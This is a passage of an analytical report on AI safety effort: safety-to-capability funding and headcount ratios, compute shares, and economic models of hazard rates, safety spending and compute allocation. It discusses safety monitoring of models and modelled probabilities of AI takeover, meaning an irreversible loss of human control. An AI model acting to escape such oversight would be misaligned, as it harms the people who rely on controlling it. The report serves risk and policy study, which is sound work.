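All nine ratios describe the same year, but the largest is about 145 times the smallest. Widening the definition of safety (moving down a column) changes the ratio eightfold, and changing the total (moving along a row) changes it nearly eighteenfold. On a logarithmic scale, the definition of safety accounts for about two fifths of the spread and the choice of total for about three fifths.

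One can therefore get a ratio near 1 to 100 without especially pessimistic assumptions, by comparing outside safety grants with everything OpenAI and Anthropic spend, including on sales staff and the chips used to serve customers.

No pair of totals for 2025 gives a ratio of safety funding to investment near 1 to 10,000. For 2024, the narrowest safety total, $46 million, and roughly $240 billion of cloud investment give a ratio of 1 to 5,200. A more extreme ratio requires totals from different years. The nearly $700 billion that Axios reported as expected investment for 2026 is about 6,300 times McAleese's total for safety grants in 2024 and 15,000 times the $46 million. Safety funding rose quickly after 2024, so using a 2024 safety total with 2026 investment makes the gap look much larger.

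For a model of how leading companies develop AI, the first column is the relevant one.

### Running the ratio model

The ratio formula needs one growth rate for each side, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. *Safety Research & Resources* contains two rates for the same people. It gives the field's growth as 25 percent a year, but its own totals rise from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, which is 40 percent a year.

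*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives totals of about 650 and 900 for the years between McAleese's two counts, which would mean that annual growth slowed from 63 percent to 38 and then 22 percent. But a straight line between the two counts passes through 633 and 867, so the middle figures are probably interpolated. If so, growth appears to slow only because the same yearly increase is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Ordinary counting errors matter far less. One version of the paper has 489 non-technical staff and another has 500, which changes the growth rate by about half a percentage point.

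Suppose capability effort grows by 35 percent a year, the middle of the range for the whole field. If safety effort grows by 25 percent, the ratio after ten years is

(1.25 / 1.35)^10 = 0.46

of its starting value. If safety effort grows by 40 percent, the ratio is 1.44 times its starting value. Both pairs of rates fit the headcount evidence. The next table extends the calculation to the full range.

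| Safety growth | Capability 30% | Capability 35% | Capability 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 2.10 | 1.44 | 1.00 |

Six of the nine combinations lower the ratio, two raise it and one leaves it unchanged. The rates are not equally credible, so this count doesn't imply a two in three chance that the ratio is falling. The 16 percent comes from back-dated headcounts, and a wider definition of non-technical work considerably raises the 40 percent. The 26 percent rate for technical researchers avoids both problems and lowers the ratio in every column. But a narrower comparison of the same two counts gives 40 percent, and the 2026 fellowship graduates also suggest a rate near that. The ratio looks more likely to be falling than rising, but not by enough to justify a model that lets it move in only one direction.

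Over shorter periods, the sign of the gap in growth rates matters less than the starting ratio. A gap of plus five percentage points (40 percent against 35) raises the ratio by 20 percent in five years, and a gap of minus five (30 against 35) lowers it by 17 percent. But the number of technical safety researchers today could easily be twice McAleese's count. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, 80,000 Hours puts the number at "several thousand people" under a wider definition that includes researchers at the large companies and universities.

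Suppose the ratio of safety to capability effort could be either 1 to 50 or 1 to 25 today. If safety effort grows five percentage points a year faster, the ratio after five years is 1 to 42 or 1 to 21. If it grows five points slower, the ratio is 1 to 60 or 1 to 30. A forecast that uses the wrong starting ratio can therefore be off by a factor of two even if its growth rates are exactly right, while one that only gets the sign of the gap wrong is off by a factor of about 1.4. A five-point gap takes about 19 years to double or halve the ratio, so a proper count of today's researchers would improve a five-year forecast more than better estimates of growth would.

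Uncertainty about the starting ratio of safety to capability effort matters more than the gap between their growth rates only when that gap is small. If company research staff grow by 75 percent a year and safety staff by 26 percent, the ratio of safety to research staff falls by four fifths in five years. Such growth rates can't last, however. Anthropic's staff has recently tripled each year, and at that pace the company would have more than nine million employees by 2033. A ten-year model run should therefore let company growth rates fall toward those of the wider field.

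### Why compute and headcount can disagree

A company can give safety research a constant share of its compute while safety researchers become a smaller part of its staff. Suppose that in one year its safety staff grows by 26 percent, its capability staff by 75 percent and its research compute fourfold, with safety's share of compute unchanged. The ratio of safety to capability effort then falls by 28 percent when measured by staff and stays the same when measured by compute. Compute per safety researcher rises to 3.2 times its earlier level, and compute per capability researcher to 2.3 times.

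A model can combine the labour and compute ratios using Greenblatt's function, which weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. Safety research then speeds up 2.12 times and capability research 2.54 times, so the ratio of safety speed to capability speed falls by 17 percent, between the other two results. But safety work probably depends less on compute. If its weights are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, it speeds up only 1.78 times and the ratio falls by 30 percent, because keeping a constant share of compute then does little to offset slower hiring.

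Nobody knows whether safety's share of research compute has risen, fallen or stayed constant. Anthropic's data cover only one week, so they can't show a trend, but they do make slow growth in safety compute hard to believe. If Anthropic's research compute quadrupled in the year to July 2026 and its safety compute grew by only 26 percent, the growth rate for technical safety researchers, its safety share must have fallen from 19 percent to 6. Unless the company was giving nearly a fifth of its research compute to safety in mid-2025, its safety compute grew faster than the safety workforce.

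Using AI agents for research widens the difference between the two units. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A headcount doesn't include any of this use. No published series separates safety researchers' use from everyone else's, so the growth can't be divided between safety and capability effort.

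A company could also close the growth gap in compute by reserving a fixed percentage of its research compute for safety work. As long as it kept to that percentage, safety compute and capability compute would grow at the same rate, whatever happened to its hiring. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work, among other policies, alongside its compute estimate.

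### The case that safety is falling behind

Of the people who have said publicly that capability is outpacing safety, Anthropic's chief executive has the most relevant inside knowledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that capability work must slow down so that prevention has time to keep up. He dates the change to roughly the summer of 2026, when progress became much faster. He also writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to AI risks. Both statements can be true because he is comparing results, and a company's safety effort can grow quickly but still produce too little safety progress.

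METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, which supports him on the capability side. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that he made his appeal while METR was still at work inside the company. No outside group has made a comparable assessment of safety research. If AI has doubled the pace of both, the balance between them hasn't changed. The worry is that capability work is easier to speed up because its results are easier to check automatically.

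Hiring also suggests that capability effort is growing faster. Research staff at the leading companies probably grow by 50 to 100 percent a year, faster than nearly every estimate for safety researchers in the field as a whole. The absolute gap in spending is also widening, regardless of how the ratio changes. Outside funders of safety work expected to give about $1.2 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, while the compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to rise by $42 billion to $56 billion.

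There is a little direct evidence on how one company's allocation changed. Five people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the team's trouble getting compute worsened after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. This suggests that safety's share of compute fell over the following months, but the evidence covers only one team, which OpenAI later dissolved, and includes no figures.

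### The case that it is keeping up

The best evidence that safety effort is growing faster comes from publications. Safety's share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 8 percent in 2026. Relabelling and AI-written papers inflate that rise, but the true share still rose unless they account for nearly all of it. Most of these papers come from authors outside the organisations that McAleese lists, so the headcounts that show slow growth in safety may miss the fastest-growing part of the field. If the headcounts now miss more people than they used to, the number of technical safety researchers may have grown by as much as 59 percent a year, compared with 30 to 40 percent for AI research in general.

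Funding data also give little support to the idea that safety effort is collapsing relative to capability effort. Outside safety grants were about 1/43 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills in 2025, and between 1/37 and 1/44 in 2026. The companies' spending roughly triples in a year, so grants had to grow about as fast to keep the ratio steady. However, that growth depends on a handful of donors, and not all of the money has reached researchers yet.

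The compute used for safeguards has grown too. In 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool-using training and testing of its stronger models, and to all use of its Astra model. OpenAI said the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as running the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team in 2023. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its compute it monitors. If the monitored work equalled 30 percent of its research compute, the monitoring would use another 6 percent, as much as all safety research in Anthropic's estimate.

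An expansion like this raises safety effort sharply, but only once. After that, monitoring at a constant 20 percent grows only as fast as the work it covers. Monitoring, like safety classifiers, also belongs in the hazard rate of most race models, so it can't offset a shortage of research.

McAleese makes a different argument, that the ratio may not matter much. He thinks past projects suggest that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem, however many others work on something else. One reader replied that too little effort would be a much worse mistake than too much. If McAleese is right, a model should estimate when safety researchers will have done enough, and capability growth matters only because it sets the deadline. Suppose the work takes 30,000 researcher-years, an invented figure, and starts with today's 1,100 people. If their number grows by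 25 percent a year, they finish in just under nine years, and at 40 percent they finish in just under seven. The disputed growth rate therefore changes the finish date by about two years, which is a lot if the deadline is close.

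## What the estimates do to economic models of risk and safety spending

Economists usually treat safety as something a society buys by giving up some consumption for a lower hazard rate. To judge whether it buys enough, we need an estimate of its current spending, and the available estimates have changed greatly within a few years.

| | About 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety spending | $40 million | $120 million | $2.4 billion |
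| What the total includes | Grants in 2019 | Grants from three funds, plus McAleese's estimates for companies and universities | Giving expected from nine funders, plus Anthropic's safety compute |

The sixtyfold rise overstates real growth because the later totals include more kinds of spending.

### Wealth and the hazard rate

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* alone in 2019. In Aschenbrenner's original model, written here with simpler letters,

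hazard rate = k × C^p / H^q

C is the economy's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods, such as pollution control and secure laboratories, and k is a constant. A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the hazard rate by p percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety output lowers it by q percent.

If a fixed share of workers and scientists works on safety, C and H grow at the same rate, and the hazard rate grows at p − q times that rate. The hazard rate therefore falls without any increase in that share if q is larger than p, but if p is larger, it grows without limit unless society keeps moving people into safety work.

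Growing wealth gives people a reason to shift effort into safety. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, a richer person gains little from consuming more but has a lot to lose by dying, so the value of a year of life rises relative to a year's consumption. Even people who care little about the distant future then put a growing share of their effort into safety, and the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero.

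This works only if p isn't too much larger than q. Safety technology comes from research. In this model, long-run growth in output per person is population growth times a factor m, which is larger when research is more productive. If p/q is greater than 1 + m, the hazard rate keeps rising even when nearly everyone works on safety. Aschenbrenner takes a range of 0.5 to 2 for m from earlier research, so the limit on p/q is between 1.5 and 3.

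Aschenbrenner had no good data on safety spending, so he inferred from broad trends that p is probably larger than q. Existential risk seems to have risen over the past century, although the share of output spent on safety does not seem to have fallen.

The AI safety totals can now fill that gap, but the result is absurd. The totals grew by about 80 percent a year from 2019 to 2026. If consumption grew by 3 percent a year and the hazard rate did not fall, p must be about 20 times q, which is far beyond the limit, and catastrophe is certain. Even if the 2019 total was ten times too low and the 2026 total was right, spending grew by 29 percent a year and p is still about 9 times q.

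The problem is that safety effort, H, includes every safeguard against every existential danger, such as nuclear security and climate policy. AI safety grants are a tiny and unusually fast-growing part of it. If safety effort in this broad sense grew by less than about 4.5 percent a year, the same calculation would no longer imply certain catastrophe. Nobody has measured that growth rate, and better counts of AI safety grants would not help measure it.

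Aschenbrenner's simulation, which he presents as an illustration rather than a calibration, shows how broad the definition is. He chose its parameters so that about 95 percent of today's workers produce consumption goods. The other 5 percent would be about 175 million people worldwide, about 160,000 times McAleese's count of 1,100.

### The later version of the model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simplified the model in 2024. Technology determines A, the most that society could consume, which grows at a constant rate g. Society actually consumes C = xA and gives up the rest for safety, by spending on it or by banning risky products. The hazard rate becomes

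hazard rate = k × A^a × x^b

where b is larger than a, so a society that spends all its extra income on safety can lower the risk.

While people are poor, they choose x = 1 and give up nothing for safety, so the hazard rate rises with technology. Later they start to cut x. The long-run result follows in three steps:

1. At the best choice of x, the satisfaction lost by consuming 1 percent less equals the benefit of the lower risk. The loss is proportional to C^(1−γ). The benefit is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future, which approaches a constant if γ is above 1. The hazard rate must therefore be proportional to C^(1−γ).
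2. Substituting x = C/A into the hazard function shows that the hazard rate is also proportional to C^b / A^(b−a).
3. Setting the two equal makes C^(b+γ−1) proportional to A^(b−a), so consumption grows at the rate g × (b − a)/(b + γ − 1). The hazard rate falls γ − 1 times as fast as consumption grows.

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. At γ = 1 the hazard rate still falls, but so slowly that the accumulated risk makes catastrophe certain.

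Trammell and Aschenbrenner took γ = 1.5, growth of 2 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent from macroeconomic research. They also matched an estimate that a year of life is worth about four times a year's consumption. Today's hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year is an often-cited figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. They chose a = 1 and b = 2 partly to make the graph easy to read. With these values, the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, so halving it takes more than 170 years. The chance of long-run survival, starting today, is about 65 percent.

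Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't use measured safety spending as an input to their simulation. They mention an estimate that $100 million was spent on work on all existential risks in 2020, but only to show that people now make some effort. They think the figure greatly understates safety effort because it leaves out the consumption that people lose to regulation.

Putting the AI safety totals into their hazard function barely changes the hazard rate. AI safety spending was 0.00004 percent of world output (roughly $100 trillion a year) in 2020, 0.0001 percent in 2023 and 0.002 percent in 2026. Spending the 2026 share on safety lowers the hazard rate by about 0.005 percent of its value. If true spending is ten times higher, the reduction is 0.05 percent. Both reductions are negligible compared with the effect of γ. Reducing γ from 1.5 to 0.9 would lower the chance of long-run survival from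 65 percent to zero.

In the simulation, the best amount to give up for safety is zero today and for about the next 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this result depends on the shape of the hazard function near x = 1, and that a different shape would justify some spending earlier without affecting the long run, so the simulation isn't a serious argument against current spending.

They conclude that a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because society would spend less time in a dangerous period. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero. This result is strongest if the danger comes from having a technology. If the danger comes from each new discovery, and society does not respond with safety policy, faster growth may have no effect on total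 risk or may increase it.

Critics doubt that wealth leads to safety in this way. In an online discussion of the 2019 version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of falling behind a rival can motivate spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, for example, companies above a certain number of competitors race toward AGI even though they expect to lose by achieving it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a detailed critique, finds some common objections weak and others strong, and concludes that the original paper shouldn't change anyone's views much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves warn that their policy results assume society chooses the best policy, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse them.

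### How much national income to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making it safer. People have income y, spend x on reducing the risk and consume c = y − x. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. People choose x to maximise

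u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption and V is the value of the rest of their lives. At the best x, the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption equals the value of the risk that the dollar could have removed:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L

Here s is the share of income to spend, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and L is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million and a year's consumption is about $56,000, so L is about 180. If the risk is 1 percent and η is 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, s is about 1.8 percent.

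In a fuller calculation, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best share to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The average best share was 8.1 percent, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. Only the value of life is based on data, while the level of risk and the effectiveness of spending are guesses.

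Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the right amount of safety spending is at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In slides for a talk, Jones said that spending a third of 1 percent, about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. The table divides these benchmarks by measured AI safety spending, counting all of that spending as American.

| Benchmark | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 | 2026, if true spending is ten times higher |
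|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2,500 times | 830 times | 42 times | 4 times |
| $310 billion | 7,800 times | 2,600 times | 130 times | 13 times |
| 8.1% of GDP ($2.5 trillion) | 63,000 times | 21,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

If the benchmarks are right, a tenfold error therefore doesn't reverse the conclusion that spending is too low, but it does change the reported size of the gap. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's paper to argue that the gap is more than a factor of 1,000. Against a benchmark of $290 billion, the gap was that large for McAleese's 2024 total of $111 million. For the broadest 2025 safety total, $1.28 billion, it is a factor of about 230.

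### A problem with the benchmark

The benchmarks are doubtful because, in Jones's baseline, safety spending costs more than the risk reduction is worth. Spending a full year's GDP, about $86,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollar spent reduces risk by only about 40 cents' worth. The model's best share, 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, costs almost 1.6 years' GDP.

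The calibration appears to include ten years of spending in the reduction in risk but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. Jones's published shares for spending periods of 5, 10 and 20 years are all consistent with this. The last column of the table shows the best share recalculated with all ten years of lost consumption.

| Case | Jones's equation | With ten years of cost (new arithmetic) |
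|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| 1% risk, plus some concern for future generations | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% (new arithmetic) | 8.3% |

By a rough calculation, the proportion of Jones's simulations in which no spending is worthwhile would rise from 33 to about 85 percent.

The case for large spending then depends on a higher risk than Jones assumed, or on some concern for future generations. Many AI researchers do expect a higher risk. In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. At 5 percent, the best level of spending is 8.3 percent of GDP, or about $2.6 trillion a year, which is about 1,000 times current spending. A fivefold increase in the estimated risk therefore raises the best level of spending from zero to trillions of dollars a year, while a tenfold error in measuring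 current spending would not change the best level at either risk estimate.

### Whether spending lowers the risk

Measured spending matters more if we use it to estimate how effective safety work is. In Jones's baseline, spending $2.4 billion a year for ten years would remove only about 0.05 percent of the removable risk. Jones didn't derive this figure from the record of safety research, and the true effect could be much larger because a few early discoveries might reduce risk a lot.

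Suppose that current spending of $2.4 billion a year removes 10 percent of the removable risk. With the total risk still at 1 percent and all ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend is about $100 billion a year, 42 times the current total. If current spending is instead $24 billion a year and removes the same 10 percent, each dollar removes less risk, and the best amount rises to about $475 billion a year, 20 times the current total.

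The error in measured spending could matter if safety work is much less effective. If measured spending is correct, spending more is worthwhile only if current work removes at least 0.13 percent of the removable risk. If true spending is ten times higher, the threshold is 1.3 percent. An effect between those two figures would justify spending more in the first case but not in the second. Nobody knows the effect well enough to say whether it exceeds either threshold.

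In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubts that η can be estimated and asks what the money would buy. Lashkari points out that both the deaths and the costs of preventing them were much clearer in the pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison. Most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast companies develop AI, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. If part of a safety budget improves capabilities, η is smaller than it looks and could even be negative.

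In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier questions whether governments value preventing extinction as highly as Jones assumes. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone and for which the technology is much better defined. She estimates that the United States spent up to $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk of destruction by an asteroid by 12 in a million. For 340 million Americans, that is about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a person's remaining life after ten years.

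If we put that lower value into Jones's equation without correcting the costs, the baseline share falls from 15.8 percent to zero. This describes how much governments have been willing to pay, not how much they should. Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly, but she warns that countries may leave the cost to others, because everyone benefits when one country reduces extinction risk.

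### When donors should spend

Private donors face a different choice, because they can invest their money now and spend more later. In 2022, two researchers modelled this choice for a single donor who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. The donor builds up two stocks. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence is the ability to affect how companies and governments develop AI. With the researchers' preferred values, the stocks change each year as follows:

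- money grows by its investment return and falls by whatever the donor spends;
- research grows by (research spending)^0.3 and loses 3 percent of its value as methods become outdated;
- influence grows by (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × c, and loses about a quarter of its value.

The factor c falls over time as other groups compete for influence. Research and influence in a given year together determine the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives that year. The donor chooses the spending schedule that gives AGI the highest overall chance of going well, given a forecast of when it will arrive.

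The researchers based several inputs on the size of the field. They estimated the total wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement at $32.3 billion, guessed that about 15 percent of it was for AI safety, and rounded the result down to $4 billion. They assumed this money was growing by 20 percent a year and that the rate would fall toward 8.5 percent. To set the starting stocks, they classified Open Philanthropy's past AI grants and assumed these made up two thirds of all spending. This gave totals of $198 million for research and $167 million for influence since the field began.

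The best spending rate until 2030 was 25 to 35 percent of the money a year for a donor who gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2030. For a median date of 2040 the rate was roughly 8 to 18 percent, and for 2050 it was 5 to 15 percent. When the researchers varied nearly all the inputs at once, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent. They estimated that donors were spending no more than 3 percent and concluded that this was too little.

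More than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Without the $17 billion he lost when the exchange failed, the 15 percent share falls to about $2.3 billion. The table gives estimates of the spending rate for three years.

| Year | Money set aside for AI safety | Spent or promised that year | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.5 billion | $40 million | 1% |
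| 2023 | $2.3 billion | $80 million | 3.5% |
| 2026 | $4 billion to $18.5 billion | $1.78 billion | 10% to 45% |

All three rates are this report's own calculations, and the stocks of money behind them are very uncertain. The 2020 figure comes from a smooth curve between the researchers' totals for 2015 and 2022. The lower figure for 2026 is their original $4 billion. The higher figure assumes that AI safety receives 5 percent of the $370 billion in philanthropic assets expected from AI companies' stock market listings.

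Donors' spending rate was below the model's recommended range in 2020 and 2023, but in 2026 it is within or above that range. The model therefore no longer clearly supports spending faster, although many people now expect AGI sooner, which raises the best rate. If the 2023 spending estimate is ten times too low and donors really spent $800 million, their rate that year was 35 percent, at the top of the range instead of below it.

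The same error has much less effect on the estimate of how much research the money produces. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the spending yields only twice as much new research. The rise in grants from $40 million to $1.78 billion, about 44-fold, roughly triples the research the field adds each year. The exponent is a guess, with a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 0.6. At the ends of that range, a tenfold error in spending changes the estimate of new research by a factor of 1.3 or 4.

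An economist who reviewed the model thought its general approach was sound but found mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending just before AGI arrived depended on whether the user entered the amount in dollars or in millions of dollars. The researchers replied that their main results assumed no such spending. The reviewer also noted that the model works only if donors act as one, because if they respond to each other's decisions, each donor's best spending schedule depends on what the others do.

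The researchers considered the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out other people's research, since its stock of research grows only through the donors' own spending. This omission has become more serious since 2022, because AI companies and universities now do much more safety research. The timing of donors' spending matters less as these groups do more of the necessary research anyway.

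## What the estimates do to models of how a company allocates computing power

Li Gan's 2026 papers model a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator that can change the division. The safety share is a direct input to these models, so measurements of it matter more here than in models of national spending. However, changing the share in the most obvious way gives a result that seems the opposite of what we would expect.

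### The model step by step

The papers cover a takeoff period, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over that period. An unregulated company develops at what Gan calls full speed, with the split of 50 percent capability research, 5 percent safety research and 45 percent customers. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Four rules determine how likely it is:

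1. The company's total compute, K, doubles every six months.
2. Capability rises at the rate φ(F) × √(xK), where x is the share of compute in capability research. Quadrupling research compute therefore doubles the pace. φ is ten times as high at the end as at the start, because stronger models do faster research.
3. Safety knowledge, S, rises by σ × y each month. σ is the yield of safety research at the full-speed share. The multiplier y depends on the current safety share s and the full-speed share s0: y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/s0).
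4. The hazard rate is (h + k × the pace of capability) × e^(−S). The term h is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of each further step up in capability.

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard at every later level of capability. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over all months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, an H of 1.39 gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

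At full speed the period lasts 18 months, but models cover the second half of the capability range in only about the last three, and three quarters of the hazard falls in those three months. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before that stage. It also extends the time spent with dangerous models, so it lowers the risk only if safety research is productive enough.

### Where the numbers come from

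The main numbers come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The example assumes that a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. In the example, that chance would fall to around 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about these matters and gives the figures "for the sake of example".

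Gan chose most of the other inputs as illustrations, including the three compute shares, the tenfold research speed-up, the square roots, and the assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The doubling time for compute is also illustrative, although Anthropic's spending has recently grown that fast. The results follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

Gan derives the yield of safety research, σ, from the 40 percent judgment. Gan treats the capped-risk regime as a 12-month pause in capability work at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share and total compute stays constant. The cumulative hazard then has to fall from 1.39 to 0.51, the value for a 40 percent probability. A year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12σ), and the year of waiting adds about 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. This gives σ = 0.086 a month,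 so each month of safety research at the 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

This may well be too high. The AI Futures Project expected the regime to push companies toward safer designs, closer monitoring and withdrawing models that misbehave, and it wanted most of the slowdown to come late, when risks are greatest, rather than as a pause at the start. Fitting σ to the whole drop from 75 to 40 percent attributes the effects of all those measures to safety research.

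### What extra safety compute achieves

In the allocation paper, the regulator may take away up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services that customers would receive during a full-speed takeoff. If capability research keeps its 50 percent of computing power, this limit allows a constant safety share of 14.8 percent and leaves customers with 35.2 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. The effect is modest because nearly tripling the safety share speeds up safety learning by only 36 percent.

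Better timing reduces the risk further. The best schedule that Gan found initially puts more than a third of all compute into safety, then returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability range. It lowers the probability to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Early safety work helps because the knowledge gained protects against nearly all the hazard, and because customers lose least when models are weak and compute is scarce. If the full-speed probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

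The regulator could take the compute from capability research instead of from customers. That gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when capability research ends. With the assumed shares, taking compute from customers does less harm if they can use the freed compute at once. Taking it from capability research does less harm when that research uses more than 64 percent of all compute, because giving up one percentage point then delays progress less.

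Measured research shares fall on both sides of 64 percent. OpenAI's was about three quarters in 2024, according to an estimate Gan cites, but in 2025 the shares were about 50 percent at OpenAI and about 60 percent at Anthropic. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that paying customers used at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73 percent for research, internal use and free users. On that basis, Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. This measurement of compute use changes a policy conclusion, although the conclusion also depends on the model's assumption about how quickly extra services lose their value to customers.

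Competition weakens the effect of a larger safety share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose their own research shares. Requiring each to put 25 percent of its compute into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the pace of development stayed the same, the probability would fall to about 46 percent (calculated for this report), so the companies evidently offset some of the added safety by developing AI faster. A common limit on research shares lowers the probability to 4.1 percent by lengthening the takeoff to 69 months.

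Safety research can also help sustain a pause between two countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement that becomes harder to maintain as compute grows, because more compute makes secret cheating faster. In the paper's example, the agreement holds for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both countries do matched and verified safety research.

### The assumed 5 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent

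Gan's 5 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent are fractions of different totals. When the table converts them to the same total, Gan's is the larger share. The last row's safety share includes all work that serves both safety and capability, on the assumption that this work takes a tenth of research compute.

| | Safety share of research compute | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's assumption | 9.1% | 5% |
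| Anthropic's estimate, if research takes 55% of compute | 6% | 3.3% |
| Anthropic's estimate, if research takes 73% of compute | 6% | 4.4% |
| Anthropic with mixed work included, if research takes 55% | 16% | 8.8% |

The 55 percent is the total for capability and safety research in Gan's hypothetical company. By Anthropic's own way of counting, the assumed safety share is too high by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. This error is small for an assumed number, but other companies may be much further from 5 percent. One with very few safety staff might be at 1 percent. The 20 percent that OpenAI once promised is a reasonable upper limit for a test.

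### A smaller share makes the promises easier to keep

The paper on risk ceilings examines whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard rate to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, since a foreign rival might otherwise overtake. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on the productivity of safety research, which Gan measures relative to the fitted yield, so at a productivity of 0.5 the same work produces half as much knowledge.

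The minimum follows in three steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, having the final model in use carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Knowledge must therefore reach at least ln 57, or 4.05.
2. Learning is fastest when all compute goes to safety. The multiplier is then 0.5 + 0.5 × √(1/0.05) = 2.74, so knowledge grows by at most 0.236 a month and takes at least 17.2 months to reach 4.05.
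3. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. Learning can be slower than the fitted rate by a factor of 17.2/30, so productivity must be at least 0.57.

If productivity is below 0.57, no rule can keep both promises. A productivity of 0.57 is not enough either, because the company also has to develop its models in the 30 months. Gan describes one plan that works at 0.69 or above. The company uses all its compute for safety for a year, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it and the rest can go to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, but customers get nothing for 30 months.

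We can now change the starting share, s0, and keep the hazards, the ceiling and the fitted yield as they are. The minimum becomes

lowest productivity = 1.57 / (0.5 + 0.5 × √(1/s0))

The table applies this formula and repeats the calculation for Gan's plan. All rows except the one for 5 percent are new arithmetic.

| Safety share of all compute today | Fastest learning, as a multiple of today's | Lowest productivity for any rule | Productivity needed for Gan's plan |
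|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
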